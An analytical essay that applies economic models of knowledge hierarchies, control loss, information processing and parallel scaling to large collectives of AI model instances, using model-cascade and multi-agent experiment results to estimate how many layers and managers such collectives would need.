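The other limit is preparing the work. If a million agents each finished a session as often as Carlini's did, they would need about 370,000 new assignments an hour. A good set of tests can supply many assignments at once, and in Carlini's project the agents chose their own tasks from it. Agents could also write tests and plans for one another, so people would not have to. Total preparation time would then increase with the number of workers, but it would not slow the workforce's growth, because the developer could copy planners as easily as workers.

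That solution works only if the planners can work separately. Carlini's trick with GCC worked because a finished compiler already existed to check against, and one person who understood the whole problem saw how to use it. If a project needs a new idea like that before anyone else can start, a million briefed and fully skilled copies may have to wait for it.

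## Are layers of experts needed when expertise can be copied?

Human firms have layers partly because some people know more than others. A junior accountant who meets an unfamiliar tax question asks a senior one, who may ask a partner. Copies of one AI model have the same knowledge in their weights, so an instance that is stuck has little to gain from asking another that has read the same material. A collective might therefore need far fewer layers than a firm of the same size. But a knowledgeable model costs more to run than a simple one, which can still be a reason to have layers.

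### Why workers pass problems up

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, explains layers of experts as a way to save on the cost of learning. In his model, workers face both common and rare problems. They can solve only the problems they have learned about, and learning about more of them costs more. Someone working alone would learn the common problems and stop when the next one is too rare to justify the cost of learning it.

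People can do better as a team, because a worker who is stuck can ask an expert who has learned the rarer problems, and one expert can serve many workers. Each request takes some of the expert's time, even if the expert doesn't know the answer. The workers should therefore learn the most common problems and leave the rarer ones to the experts. If the experts knew the common problems and the workers the rarer ones, they could swap some of what they know. Both would have as much to learn as before and the team would solve the same problems, but the workers would ask for help less often. If some problems are too rare even for these experts, the firm can add a smaller layer of experts above them. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy.

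The argument assumes that workers cannot tell who has the solution to a problem. If they could, they would go straight to the right specialist, and layers of experts would be unnecessary. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of research based on the model, describes workers who "don't know what they don't know".

The number of workers that one expert can serve follows from the expert's time. Suppose each worker attempts one problem per unit of time and solves a share *z* of them alone. Each request for help takes *h* units of the expert's time, so *n* workers use up *hn*(1 − *z*). The expert has one unit of time to give, which means that

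*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)).

If workers solve 90 per cent of problems and each request takes a tenth of a unit of the expert's time, one expert can serve 100 workers. The number rises to 1,000 if workers solve 99 per cent and drops to 20 if they solve only half. This calculation counts only the time spent answering questions, so a manager who also has to follow what everyone is doing may run out of attention with far fewer workers.

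A firm with one expert for every 100 workers can save a great deal on training. Suppose a course teaches people to solve the rarest 10 per cent of problems. The firm can send all 100 workers on it, or it can hire one more person as the expert and train only them. Hiring the expert is cheaper if the course costs more per person than about 1 per cent of what a worker earns while the training stays useful.

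Some evidence from human firms fits the model. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe research finding that French firms cut wages in their existing layers when they grow by adding a new one, and raise wages when they grow without adding one. The model predicts this, because a new layer of experts allows everyone below to know less. Garicano and Hubbard use census data on thousands of American law offices to argue that in a larger market each person's knowledge becomes narrower but deeper, and each manager has more workers.

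### When learning costs nothing

Once a developer has trained one model, copies of it need no training in anything the weights already contain. In the example above, the course becomes free, so the firm would give it to all 100 workers and save the expert's salary.

AI also makes communication easier, which would normally add layers. According to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, this happens because each expert can serve more workers, who can then get by with less knowledge, whereas easier learning reduces the number of layers because workers have fewer questions. But if learning takes no time or effort, even a quick question wastes time, since nobody higher up knows more than the person asking.

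Copying also removes a limit on size that some versions of the model include. In the basic version, a firm can double its output by setting up a second, identical hierarchy, so its average cost stays the same. The economists Lorenzo Caliendo and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg added a rule that every firm has exactly one person at the top, because chief executives cannot easily replicate themselves. Under this rule, for a given number of layers, average cost first falls and then rises as output grows. A developer can copy the instance at the top as easily as any other, so a shortage of knowledge at the top would not make a larger collective more expensive to run.

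Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, modeled how AI would change an economy of knowledge hierarchies. They start with people who differ in knowledge and work alone or in firms of at most two layers, where Garicano's formula sets the span. They then add AI agents that all run on one model and therefore have the same knowledge. Each agent uses one unit of compute and can do exactly what an equally knowledgeable person can. A firm may use AI agents as workers or as experts, but it never uses them as both.

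In one of their examples, each request takes half a unit of time and the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, so one expert can serve 13.3 AI workers. Those workers would produce 11.3 units of output on their own. With a human expert who can solve 95 per cent of problems, they produce 12.7. The gain of 1.3 units exceeds the 0.95 that this person would produce alone, so the firm benefits from a second layer. With another AI agent as the expert, output stays at 11.3, because that agent fails on the same problems as the workers. The firm also loses the 0.85 units that the agent could have produced by working on its own problems.

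Ide and Talamàs prove that in their model economy no worker knows more than the AI and no expert knows less. An AI that knows only as much as an ordinary worker moves some people from routine work into expert roles, while one that knows as much as an expert moves some experts into routine work. When there is more compute than work to do, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, but the most knowledgeable people still work as experts and handle the problems it cannot solve.

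A layer above the AI workers therefore depends on people who know more than the AI does. Without people, every agent in this model would work alone. A real collective might still need layers to assign work or combine it, but those layers would not be ranked by expertise.

### Small models and large ones

Ide and Talamàs assume a single AI model because they expect firms to use their compute on the best one available. In an extension with several models, a weaker model stays in use only if it needs substantially less compute. By contrast, people with very different amounts of knowledge can all have a role in the economy, because an expert's time is as limited as anyone else's.

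Small models do need much less compute than large ones. Suppose it costs 1 to try a problem on a small model and 20 to try it on a large one, and the small model can solve 90 per cent of the problems. Sending everything to the large model costs 20 per problem. Trying the small one first costs

1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. It looks like Garicano's hierarchy, with common problems at the bottom and rare ones at the top, but it saves compute instead of training. The large model attempts only a tenth of the problems but uses two thirds of the compute.

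More generally, if the small model costs *s* per problem, the large one costs *L* and the small one solves a share *z* of the problems, the cascade costs *s* + (1 − *z*)*L* per problem. That is less than *L* whenever *z* is greater than *s*/*L*, so in this example the small model is worth trying if it solves more than 5 per cent of the problems. The cascade would cost 11 per problem if the small model solved half of them, and 1.2 if it solved 99 per cent.

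None of these figures depends on the size of the collective. The total is 30 for ten problems and 30 million for ten million, so layers of this kind are not a diseconomy of scale. A developer with spare compute can also start more copies of the large model when many problems arrive at once, whereas problems sent to a human expert would have to wait.

### When a model cannot tell that it has failed

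The figure of 3 assumes that the small model escalates every problem it gets wrong and no others. Garicano's workers can do this because they know when they are stuck. An AI model may confidently give a wrong answer, or escalate a problem it has already solved.

Suppose the small model passes a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right answers up to the large model. The cost per problem is then 1 + 20(0.1*d* + 0.9*f*). If the large model is always right, a share 0.1(1 − *d*) of the final answers is wrong.

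| What the small model passes up | Cost per problem | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All its wrong answers and nothing else | 3 | 0% |
| Nothing | 1 | 10% |
| Half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones | 3.8 | 5% |
| Half of everything, at random | 11 | 5% |
| All its wrong answers and half its right ones | 12 | 0% |
| Everything | 21 | 0% |

Using only the small model, without passing any problems up to the large one, has a low cost only if its mistakes are ignored. If each unnoticed error does damage worth *D*, the small model alone costs 1 + 0.1*D* per problem, which is more than the large model's 20 once *D* exceeds 190. The damage could easily be that large in a large collective, where many other instances may build on a wrong answer before anyone notices it.

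*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) simulated cascades using real models' answers. Burleigh works at Khan Academy, an educational charity whose chatbot questions students about their mathematics. The models made 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a student had shown the understanding that a marking criterion required. Small models agreed with the majority of three human markers 88 to 92 per cent of the time, and large ones 91 to 93 per cent. Each small model also estimated the probability that its decision was correct, and the cascade passed the decision to a large model if that probability was below a chosen cut-off.

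The last column of the table compares agreement with the human markers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Small and large model | Cost of large relative to small | Passed up | Saving | Agreement, cascade and large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 6 times | 7% | 76% | 0.802 and 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 23 times | 47% | 49% | 0.763 and 0.770 |
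| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 14 times | 13% | 81% | 0.783 and 0.810 |

Haiku's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, so it passed few decisions up to Opus, and the cascade did almost as well as Opus alone. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident and passed nearly half of its decisions up to the large model. If it had passed up only 7 per cent, the saving would have been 89 per cent instead of 49. Flash-Lite reported almost the same high confidence every time, and no confidence cut-off could make its cascade as accurate as the large model.

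These were short decisions about four mathematics exercises, and cascades may work less well on harder tasks. According to *Conformal Cascade* (2026), models are most overconfident on questions that need a lot of reasoning, which are also the ones that benefit most from a stronger model. No confidence cut-off can therefore separate confident mistakes from easy questions. The paper proposes that the model instead produce a set of plausible answers and pass the question to a stronger model unless the set contains only one. This puts a statistical limit on the share of wrong answers. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), correcting the confidence scores made the choice between a small and a large model more consistent. The small model's confidence matters much less when an outside test can check its answer, such as whether a program compiles.

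Poor confidence scores also limit the number of useful layers. In theory, adding a medium-sized model that cost 5 and could solve 99 per cent of problems would reduce the average cost from 3 with two layers to 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.7 with three. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, looked for such gains with eight models, five sets of test questions and nine ways of measuring confidence. Cascades of two models answered 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more questions correctly than the best single model for the same money. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

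Bouchard traced this to the confidence scores. A low score often means that a question is hard for every model, so the cascade pays for larger models that also get it wrong. When Bouchard replaced the real scores with simulated ones that accurately reflected only the current model's mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five sets. Burleigh's data show a similar pattern. Opus raised agreement with the human markers from 0.21 to 0.47 on the decisions that Haiku passed to it, still far below the 0.83 that Haiku achieved on the decisions it kept.

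The eight models Bouchard tested included older ones such as GPT-4o, and the tests used single questions instead of long projects. Still, a collective of any size may need only two layers of skill, whereas a million people need six layers of management if each manager has ten subordinates.

### Who checks the work

A firm that cannot trust a model's confidence can have someone check every answer. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies a firm that does this with human staff. The firm employs junior workers, who know part of the job, and experts, who know all of it. The AI's mistakes look like correct answers, so only someone who understands a task can check the AI's answer. The firm can use AI to do routine tasks, to help workers with harder ones, to answer workers' questions in place of an expert, or to help experts answer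 faster. In all four cases, the number of workers per expert falls at first as the AI improves, and rises only later.

When AI does the routine tasks, a firm needs fewer junior workers, but nearly as many hard cases reach the experts as before. As the AI becomes more capable, the firm hires juniors with more knowledge, partly because they must understand the work they check. These juniors refer fewer questions to the experts, and eventually the number of experts falls faster than the number of juniors.

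The fall in workers per expert can be slight. With the costs from one of Xu and colleagues' examples, and an AI that gets a tenth of its tasks wrong, their formula gives 3.4 workers per expert before the firm adopts AI, 3.25 when the AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, 3.4 again at 60 per cent and 10.6 at 90 per cent. If the AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the expert layer disappears and only fully knowledgeable workers remain.

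Xu and colleagues say their model fits employment data from after 2022, in which early-career jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent while senior jobs held steady or increased. But firms could have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

This model has separate juniors and experts because knowledgeable people cost more to employ. The firm prefers to hire only fully knowledgeable workers if a question to an expert takes longer than 2*k*/(*k* + 2*w*), where *w* is basic pay and *k* is the premium for knowledge. Copies of one AI model carry no such premium, so *k* and the threshold are both zero. A firm staffed entirely by copies would therefore have no expert layer, however little time a question took, and would skip the period in which spans shrink.

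A collective of copies would still have to check its work. If checking took copies the same share of time as it takes people in the example above, it would add 40 per cent to the cost of each task, and redoing the failures would add another 8 per cent. These percentages would be the same for a thousand copies as for a million. A good checker is hard to find, because a second copy has the same weights as the first and may overlook the same mistake. A different model might catch it, but Bouchard's results suggest that different models often fail on the same questions.

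### Specialists with identical weights

Copies with identical weights can still become specialists in different subjects through what they read, because each has its own context window. One instance may have read the whole history of a payments system while another has read a set of shipping contracts.

Consulting a specialist that already has the material in its cache is often cheaper than reading the material directly. Suppose a worker instance needs information from a file of 200,000 tokens. If it reads the file itself, there is a charge for loading the file once, then a lower cached price at every further step. The specialist rereads the file only when asked a question, and then writes a short answer. If the worker takes 50 more steps but has only five questions, asking means five rereadings instead of 50. Asking also saves space in the worker's context window, since the file would fill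 a fifth of a one-million-token window.

This is Garicano's trade-off again, with reading in place of training. But a human expert can answer only one question at a time, whereas a developer can fork the specialist for each question, so a hundred workers can consult it at once. The span formula then gives the share of compute used to answer questions, rather than a limit on how many workers one specialist can serve.

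A developer could also make specialists by training copies separately on different subjects, but the case for doing so is uncertain. Ide and Talamàs cite research from 2023 in which a version of GPT-4 did better on various financial tasks than BloombergGPT, a model trained on financial data. Specialists that differ only in what they have read are also easier to combine than separately trained ones, because any other copy can open the same files. Robin Hanson's objection that copies adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge therefore applies less to them.

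Payments and shipping specialists would not need to be arranged in a hierarchy, because a worker with a question about a contract can usually tell which of them to ask. The problem is harder when a worker doesn't know that a relevant file exists. An instance might redesign a payment form without suspecting that a contract forbids the change, so it would not know to ask. A collective could reduce this risk by having some instances keep an index of what the others have read, and by sending them each plan before work begins. These instances would need a broad view of the collective's work, but no more skill than the workers.

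## How many instances can one manager direct?

Copying removes most of the need for layers of experts, but a large collective still has to find out what its members are doing and direct them. The number of management layers it needs depends on how many instances each manager can direct (its span), which is limited by how much one manager can read, understand and decide in the time available. Economists have studied this limit with models in which everyone wants the same thing, so their results carry over to copies of one AI model more easily than most research on firms does.

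### One goal, different information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory from the 1950s onwards and gave their fullest account of it in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Garicano and Prat (2011) explain in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* that more accurate information can never lower a team's expected results, because a member can always ignore it. A team whose members each know only part of the situation can therefore do no better than one mind that knows everything, and it usually does worse.

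*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) works out a simple case in which several managers each control one resource and know only their own supply. Each manager divides that supply between a joint product, which needs equal amounts of every resource, and a separate use that is worth less. Suppose one manager has engines and another has frames, and each receives one or two units a day with equal probability. An engine and a frame together make a machine worth $100, while a part sold separately brings $30. Each manager must decide how many parts to send to the factory without knowing what the other has received, and any unmatched part sent there is wasted.

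Someone who knew both supplies would earn $200 on days when both managers had two parts, $130 when only one did and $100 when neither did, which averages $140 a day. If the managers sent everything they had, they would average $125. Their best rule is to send one part each and sell any spare, which averages $130. They are loyal and make no mistakes, so the remaining loss of $10 a day arises only because neither knows what the other has. Arrow proved that the best rule in this kind of problem is always for each manager to send what they have, up to a fixed cap that is the same for everyone.

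It would be worth paying up to $10 a day for the two managers to tell each other their supplies. In a larger team, the same information can be worth much less. If ten managers each controlled one of the ten parts in a machine, and a full set of parts still brought $60 when sold separately, knowing all the supplies would help only when all ten managers had two parts. That happens on one day in 1,024, so the knowledge would be worth about four cents a day. Thomas Marschak's *Organization Structure* (2006) makes the more general point that even an organization whose members behave like "well-programmed robots" has to weigh better decisions against the cost of gathering and sending information, and that collecting everything in one place would be wasteful when a decision needs only some of it.

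Team theory can show what information is worth, but Garicano and Prat point out that it doesn't account for the resources needed to obtain it. To account for those resources, economists had to model the managers themselves.

### What each layer loses

The economist Kenneth Boulding suggested in 1966 that the leaders of large, authoritarian organizations are likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Williamson (1967) built a theory of firm size on that remark in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson also drew on Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. After 18 people had each redrawn the previous person's version, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat.

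Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* at every step down the hierarchy, *a*ᵏ remains after *k* steps. If each manager directs 10 subordinates, a million workers are six steps below the top. The workers then carry out 53 per cent of what the top manager intended if *a* is 90 per cent, and 94 per cent if *a* is 99 per cent.

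Some of this loss comes from retelling, as in Bartlett's chains, and the rest comes from limited attention. A top manager with no time to spare can learn about new parts of the firm only by knowing less about the old ones, and will also give each part less detailed orders. Williamson stressed that control loss would occur even if subordinates had exactly the same objectives as their superiors, so a shared goal would not prevent it in a collective of instances.

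His model weighs this loss against the gain from having more workers. With a span of *s*, a firm with *k* steps has *s*ᵏ workers. The formulas that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give can be rearranged to show that its profit is

*s*ᵏ(*ma*ᵏ − *c*).

Here *m* is the value a worker would produce under perfect control, after the cost of materials, and *c* is the worker's pay plus a share of the managers' pay. Another layer multiplies the number of workers by *s* and the output of each by *a*. If *a* is below 1, enough layers will push a worker's output below *c*. Williamson concluded that control loss limits the size of firms.

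The table shows how much that limit matters at different levels of fidelity, assuming a span of 10 and workers who cost half what they would produce under perfect control.

| Fidelity at each step | Left after six steps | Most profitable number of steps | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 53% | 6 | 1 million |
| 95% | 74% | 13 | 10 trillion |
| 99% | 94% | 68 | 10⁶⁸ |

At 99 per cent fidelity, the most profitable firm would have far more workers than the Earth has atoms, so something else would stop its growth long before it reached that size. Control loss can matter again when profit margins are thin. If workers cost 95 per cent of what they would produce under perfect control, the most profitable size at 99 per cent fidelity is only 10,000 workers, and fidelity must reach about 99.9 per cent to make the size limit irrelevant.

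Instances could avoid most of the loss from retelling, because software can deliver the top manager's exact words to every instance, and a manager who doubts a summary can open the original record. Economists have disagreed about whether human firms can correct such errors. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that with effective monitoring a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy of a message cannot be more faithful than the original. That is a fair objection for a chain of people, but a collective only needs copies that are as faithful as the original, and digital copies can be.

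Exact copying does not help with a manager's limited attention. A manager who has time to write only one order for a million instances will be vague about what each of them should do. Reports also have to be shortened on their way up, and an accurate summary can still leave out a fact the manager needed.

A manager with a poor picture of the situation may also ask the wrong questions. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated an honest subordinate who answers whatever the boss asks, with some noise in each message. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision rounds each, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. In an earlier version of the model, control varied but did not collapse. The collapses appeared only after they assumed that distortion grows more than proportionally as the boss's picture gets worse. The simulation shows how such a spiral could happen, but not that it must.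 A manager that sometimes checked the original records might stop it.

### Combining a million reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn new information into a decision. Garicano and Prat group his work with a 1994 model by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont under the name "hierarchies of processors".

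Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, explain the fastest arrangement that Radner found. Each of *P* managers takes an equal share of *N* reports and combines them, one at a time, into a single result. This takes *N*/*P* units of time. Half of the managers then pass their results to a colleague, who spends one unit combining the two, and the number of results keeps halving until only one is left. The whole process takes

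*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

units of time. The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones for 1,048,576 reports, a number chosen because it is a power of 2.

| Arrangement | Managers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One manager reads everything | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| One top manager over 1,024 others | 1,025 | 2,048 |
| Radner's tree | 1,024 | 1,034 |
| Radner's tree | 65,536 | 32 |
| Radner's tree | 524,288 | 21 |

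Extra managers save a great deal of time at first and then almost none. The number of results can at best halve in each unit of time, so a million reports take about 20 units even with unlimited managers. This minimum delay grows logarithmically, so doubling the number of reports adds only one unit. The flat organization has fewer layers than Radner's tree but takes about twice as long with the same number of managers, because its top manager must go through 1,024 results while everyone else waits.

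Layers can make decisions more accurate as well as faster. Schulte and Grüner consider managers who look for the best of many projects by comparing two at a time, and who sometimes discard the better one. With 1,024 projects and a 1 per cent chance of error in each comparison, a single manager working through the list has only about a 10 per cent chance of ending up with the best project, because that project may have to survive hundreds of comparisons. In Radner's tree with 512 managers, every project faces at most ten comparisons, and the best one wins about 90 per cent of the time. Layers add errors in Williamson's model because managers at each layer retell the same message, but here they reduce errors because no single manager has to make a long series of fallible decisions.

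Both results apply to information that managers can combine in any order, such as sales figures to add up or bids to compare. Many management problems involve information that can't be combined this way. For example, a manager who combines two opinions about a product's design may drop a detail that matters once a third opinion arrives.

New reports also keep arriving while managers are still working on the old ones. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) studies a firm that regularly has to estimate the total demand from all its sales offices. More managers can handle a faster flow of work, a benefit that Van Zandt and Radner also note in Bolton and Dewatripont's model. But if the firm waits to include every office, each estimate will rest on old information. Splitting the firm into divisions that each work like a small firm would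 not solve this, because each would forecast only its own demand and somebody would still have to combine the forecasts.

Growth does not always make decisions worse in this model. A large firm can use fresh reports from some offices and older ones from others. It may be able to use what it learns about one market to predict another, and unrelated surprises in different markets partly cancel out. Van Zandt and Radner find that these advantages outweigh the delay under some assumptions but not others.

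*Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that faster managers make larger hierarchies worthwhile, but a faster-changing environment favours smaller ones that leave more decisions to lower levels. AI managers that read and decide much faster than people could therefore run larger organizations if their environment kept changing at its present pace. If their rivals and customers also used AI, the environment might speed up as much as the managers did. These delays all come from reading and thinking, and message travel time would add to them.

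### What fits in one window

An AI manager can combine hundreds of reports in a single request, because they can all fit in its context window. But a window of a million tokens could hold only one token from each of a million subordinates, with no room left for the manager's own instructions. Useful reports are longer than that, so a large collective would still need summaries and layers of managers.

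Suppose the manager sets aside half of its window, or 500,000 tokens, for reports. If each report is *r* tokens long and the manager keeps the last *t* reports from each subordinate in view, it can direct at most 500,000/(*rt*) subordinates.

| Tokens per report | Reports kept per subordinate | Largest span | Layers for a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
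| 500 | 10 | 100 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

A manager can direct a thousand subordinates if it reads one short report from each and then forgets the report. If it follows each subordinate's recent work in detail, it can direct only ten, like the human manager in the earlier example. These are upper limits, since a model may not use everything in a crowded context window equally well.

Space in the top manager's context window is a tighter constraint than money. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 1,001 managers overseeing a million workers could each read 500,000 tokens for about $4,000 in total, which is less than half a cent per worker. But if the top manager reads 500,000 tokens about a million workers, it gets half a token per worker, no matter how many layers of managers are below it. Those managers choose what to leave out, and the top manager can check their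 choices only by opening a small sample of the original reports.

A collective could save attention by having instances report only when something unusual happens. Garicano and Prat describe Marschak and Radner's model of this policy, called management by exception, in which members act independently until one observes something abnormal, and then they all confer. If one instance in a thousand sent a 500-token report in each round, the reports from a million instances would fit into half of one manager's context window.

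However, events that are rare for one member are common across a large group. If each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing something abnormal in a given round, a team of ten confers in 1 per cent of rounds, a team of 1,000 in 63 per cent and a team of 10,000 in almost all of them. A large collective would have to settle most exceptions locally, which again requires local managers. The same event is also likely to look abnormal to every copy, so they might all raise the alarm together, and the manager would then receive a million reports at once.

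### A minimum of attention

Longer windows and better summaries would widen the span, but only up to a point if each subordinate always takes some minimum share of a manager's time, as *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* assumes. Its author, Alex Farach, writes the total share as

*f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*),

where *f* is the minimum, *c*₀ is the share without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm uses and *γ* measures how effectively AI saves managers' time. As *K* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the span approaches 1/*f*, a limit with the same form as Garicano's span formula. With *f* at zero, better AI would widen the span for ever.

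The minimum represents important decisions that nobody can easily test in advance. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested one. Farach accepts that computation can replace some judgements when parallel trials take few resources. A collective with spare instances could try two designs at once instead of asking a manager to choose between them, so *f* might be smaller for instances than for people.

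Farach describes the minimum as "imposed, not measured" and cites a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which tested AI models on choices taken from software and research projects. The models averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy when the deciding evidence was already in the project's record, and 21.0 per cent when it would emerge only after substantial further work. This suggests that some choices are hard to make in advance, but it does not show how much of a manager's time each subordinate needs. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* also cites a study of more than 3,100 American public firms, which reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. That is consistent with each manager directing more subordinates, but it does not show whether that number would eventually stop rising.

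Even if the minimum is real, it doesn't necessarily limit the size of a collective that can add managers. If *f* is one hundredth, managers add about 1 per cent to the number of instances, whatever the collective's size.

### What copies of the manager have to reconcile

Copying the manager solves the problem of reading, because a thousand copies can each read reports from a thousand workers at the same time and will all apply the same standards. But once the copies have read different reports, they are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, meaning they share a goal but have different information. Each copy may approve a plan that suits its own workers but conflicts with a plan another copy has approved.

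The number of conflicts can grow much faster than the number of managers. If every pair of managers has a one-in-10,000 chance of making incompatible decisions in each round, 1,000 managers produce about 50 conflicts per round and 10,000 managers produce about 5,000. Somebody has to notice each conflict and understand both sides. Grouping units well can reduce the number of conflicts. Garicano and Prat describe a result by the economist Jacques Crémer about firms whose units have unpredictable costs. The best grouping makes transfers between divisions as predictable as possible, so that managers deal with most surprises inside their own division.

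Whether identical managers help depends on the work. In earlier research that Garicano and Prat summarize, Prat showed that team members should see the world in the same way if their actions need to fit together, but differently if one member's action can substitute for another's. Copies would therefore suit a tightly coordinated operation better than a search for new ideas. Even in coordinated work, copies can interfere with one another by making the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 30 agents started at the same time and 18 of them chose the same name for a new branch of the code.

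Putting one agent in charge may not be enough to prevent such problems. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game. In some groups, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were poor however the agents were organized.

In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four discussed two options, in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have settled the matter in favour of the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task, and human groups often fail at it because they talk mainly about what everyone already knows.

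Over 400 episodes per model, groups running the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could evidently work out the answer. Most of the errors came from dividing the facts among four agents.

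The experiment probably exaggerates how often this would happen in ordinary work, where the facts that everyone knows usually support the right answer. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models also suggests that AI can become much better at pooling information. But the four agents had only a few facts each, so they could have given them all to one agent. The managers of a million instances would have too much information for that, so each would have to judge which of its own facts the others needed, without having read what they had.

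## Which work can be divided among many instances?

Copies of a manager make conflicting decisions only where their workers' tasks affect one another, so the number of instances a collective can use depends on the task as well as the workers. Computer engineers faced this problem when they began running one program on many processors, and researchers have since applied the engineers' formulas to robots and AI agents.

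### Waiting in line and keeping up

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors has limited value because part of a program has to run in sequence. His paper contained no equation, according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), but later writers turned the argument into Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work is serial and *N* workers divide the rest evenly, they finish

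1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as one worker. Suppose a job takes one instance 100 hours, and the first hour, in which it settles the design, has to come before everything else. A hundred instances would finish in just under two hours, about 50 times as fast. A million would finish in little more than one hour. No number of instances could do the job more than 100 times as fast, because the first hour would remain.

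A collective can also use extra members for a bigger job. Neil Gunther, an analyst of computer performance, describes this case in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008), using a formula by John Gustafson. If the design still takes one hour but the rest of the project grows with the number of workers, a million instances can do about 990,000 times as much work in 100 hours as one instance can. Gunther adds that engineers have found such growth difficult to achieve in practice. A project a million times larger would probably also need more than an hour of design.

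Gunther had drawn attention in 1993 to a worse possibility, in which coordinating an extra worker takes more effort than the worker contributes. His Universal Scalability Law gives the output of *N* workers, relative to one, as

*C*(*N*) = *N*/(1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1)).

The denominator is the factor by which each worker slows down as the group grows. The term with *a* represents the delay in waiting for something that only one worker can use at a time, such as a shared file. The term with *b* represents the delay in keeping each worker's copy of the same information consistent with every other worker's copy. Some tasks involve neither delay. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives the example of searching text in parallel.

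If *b* is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with *a* as the serial fraction. If *b* is above zero, output peaks and then falls, as *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) points out. The peak is at *N* = √((1 − *a*)/*b*). The table shows output for *a* = 0.01.

| Workers | *b* = 0 | *b* = one trillionth | *b* = one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
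| 100 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 83.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 49.8 |
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

When *b* is one millionth, output peaks near 1,000 workers at about 83 times what one worker produces. A million workers would get no more done than one. Cutting *b* to one trillionth moves the peak to about a million workers, but output there is only about 100 times that of one worker, because waiting now limits it to 1/*a*.

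Instances that share weights and exchange messages quickly could well have a very low *b*, but that alone would help little. Even with *b* at zero, *a* would have to be about one millionth for a million instances to match the output of 500,000 working separately. Nobody has measured either number for a collective of that size, and both would probably change whenever it reorganized, so the table is only an illustration.

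In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five AI agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks. In one version 18 were independent, and in another 16 depended on one another. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, extra agents sped up the mostly independent version most and the mostly dependent version hardly at all, as the law predicts. Even on the mostly independent version, teams sped up less than the law allows for two of the three models tested.

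Teams did much worse when the agents chose their own subtasks. The median team with assigned work was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, but the median self-organizing team was only 0.88 times as fast. Agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before finishing the ones they depended on, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, fast agents could take over work from slow ones, which roughly halved the time that agents spent waiting for the slowest member of the team.

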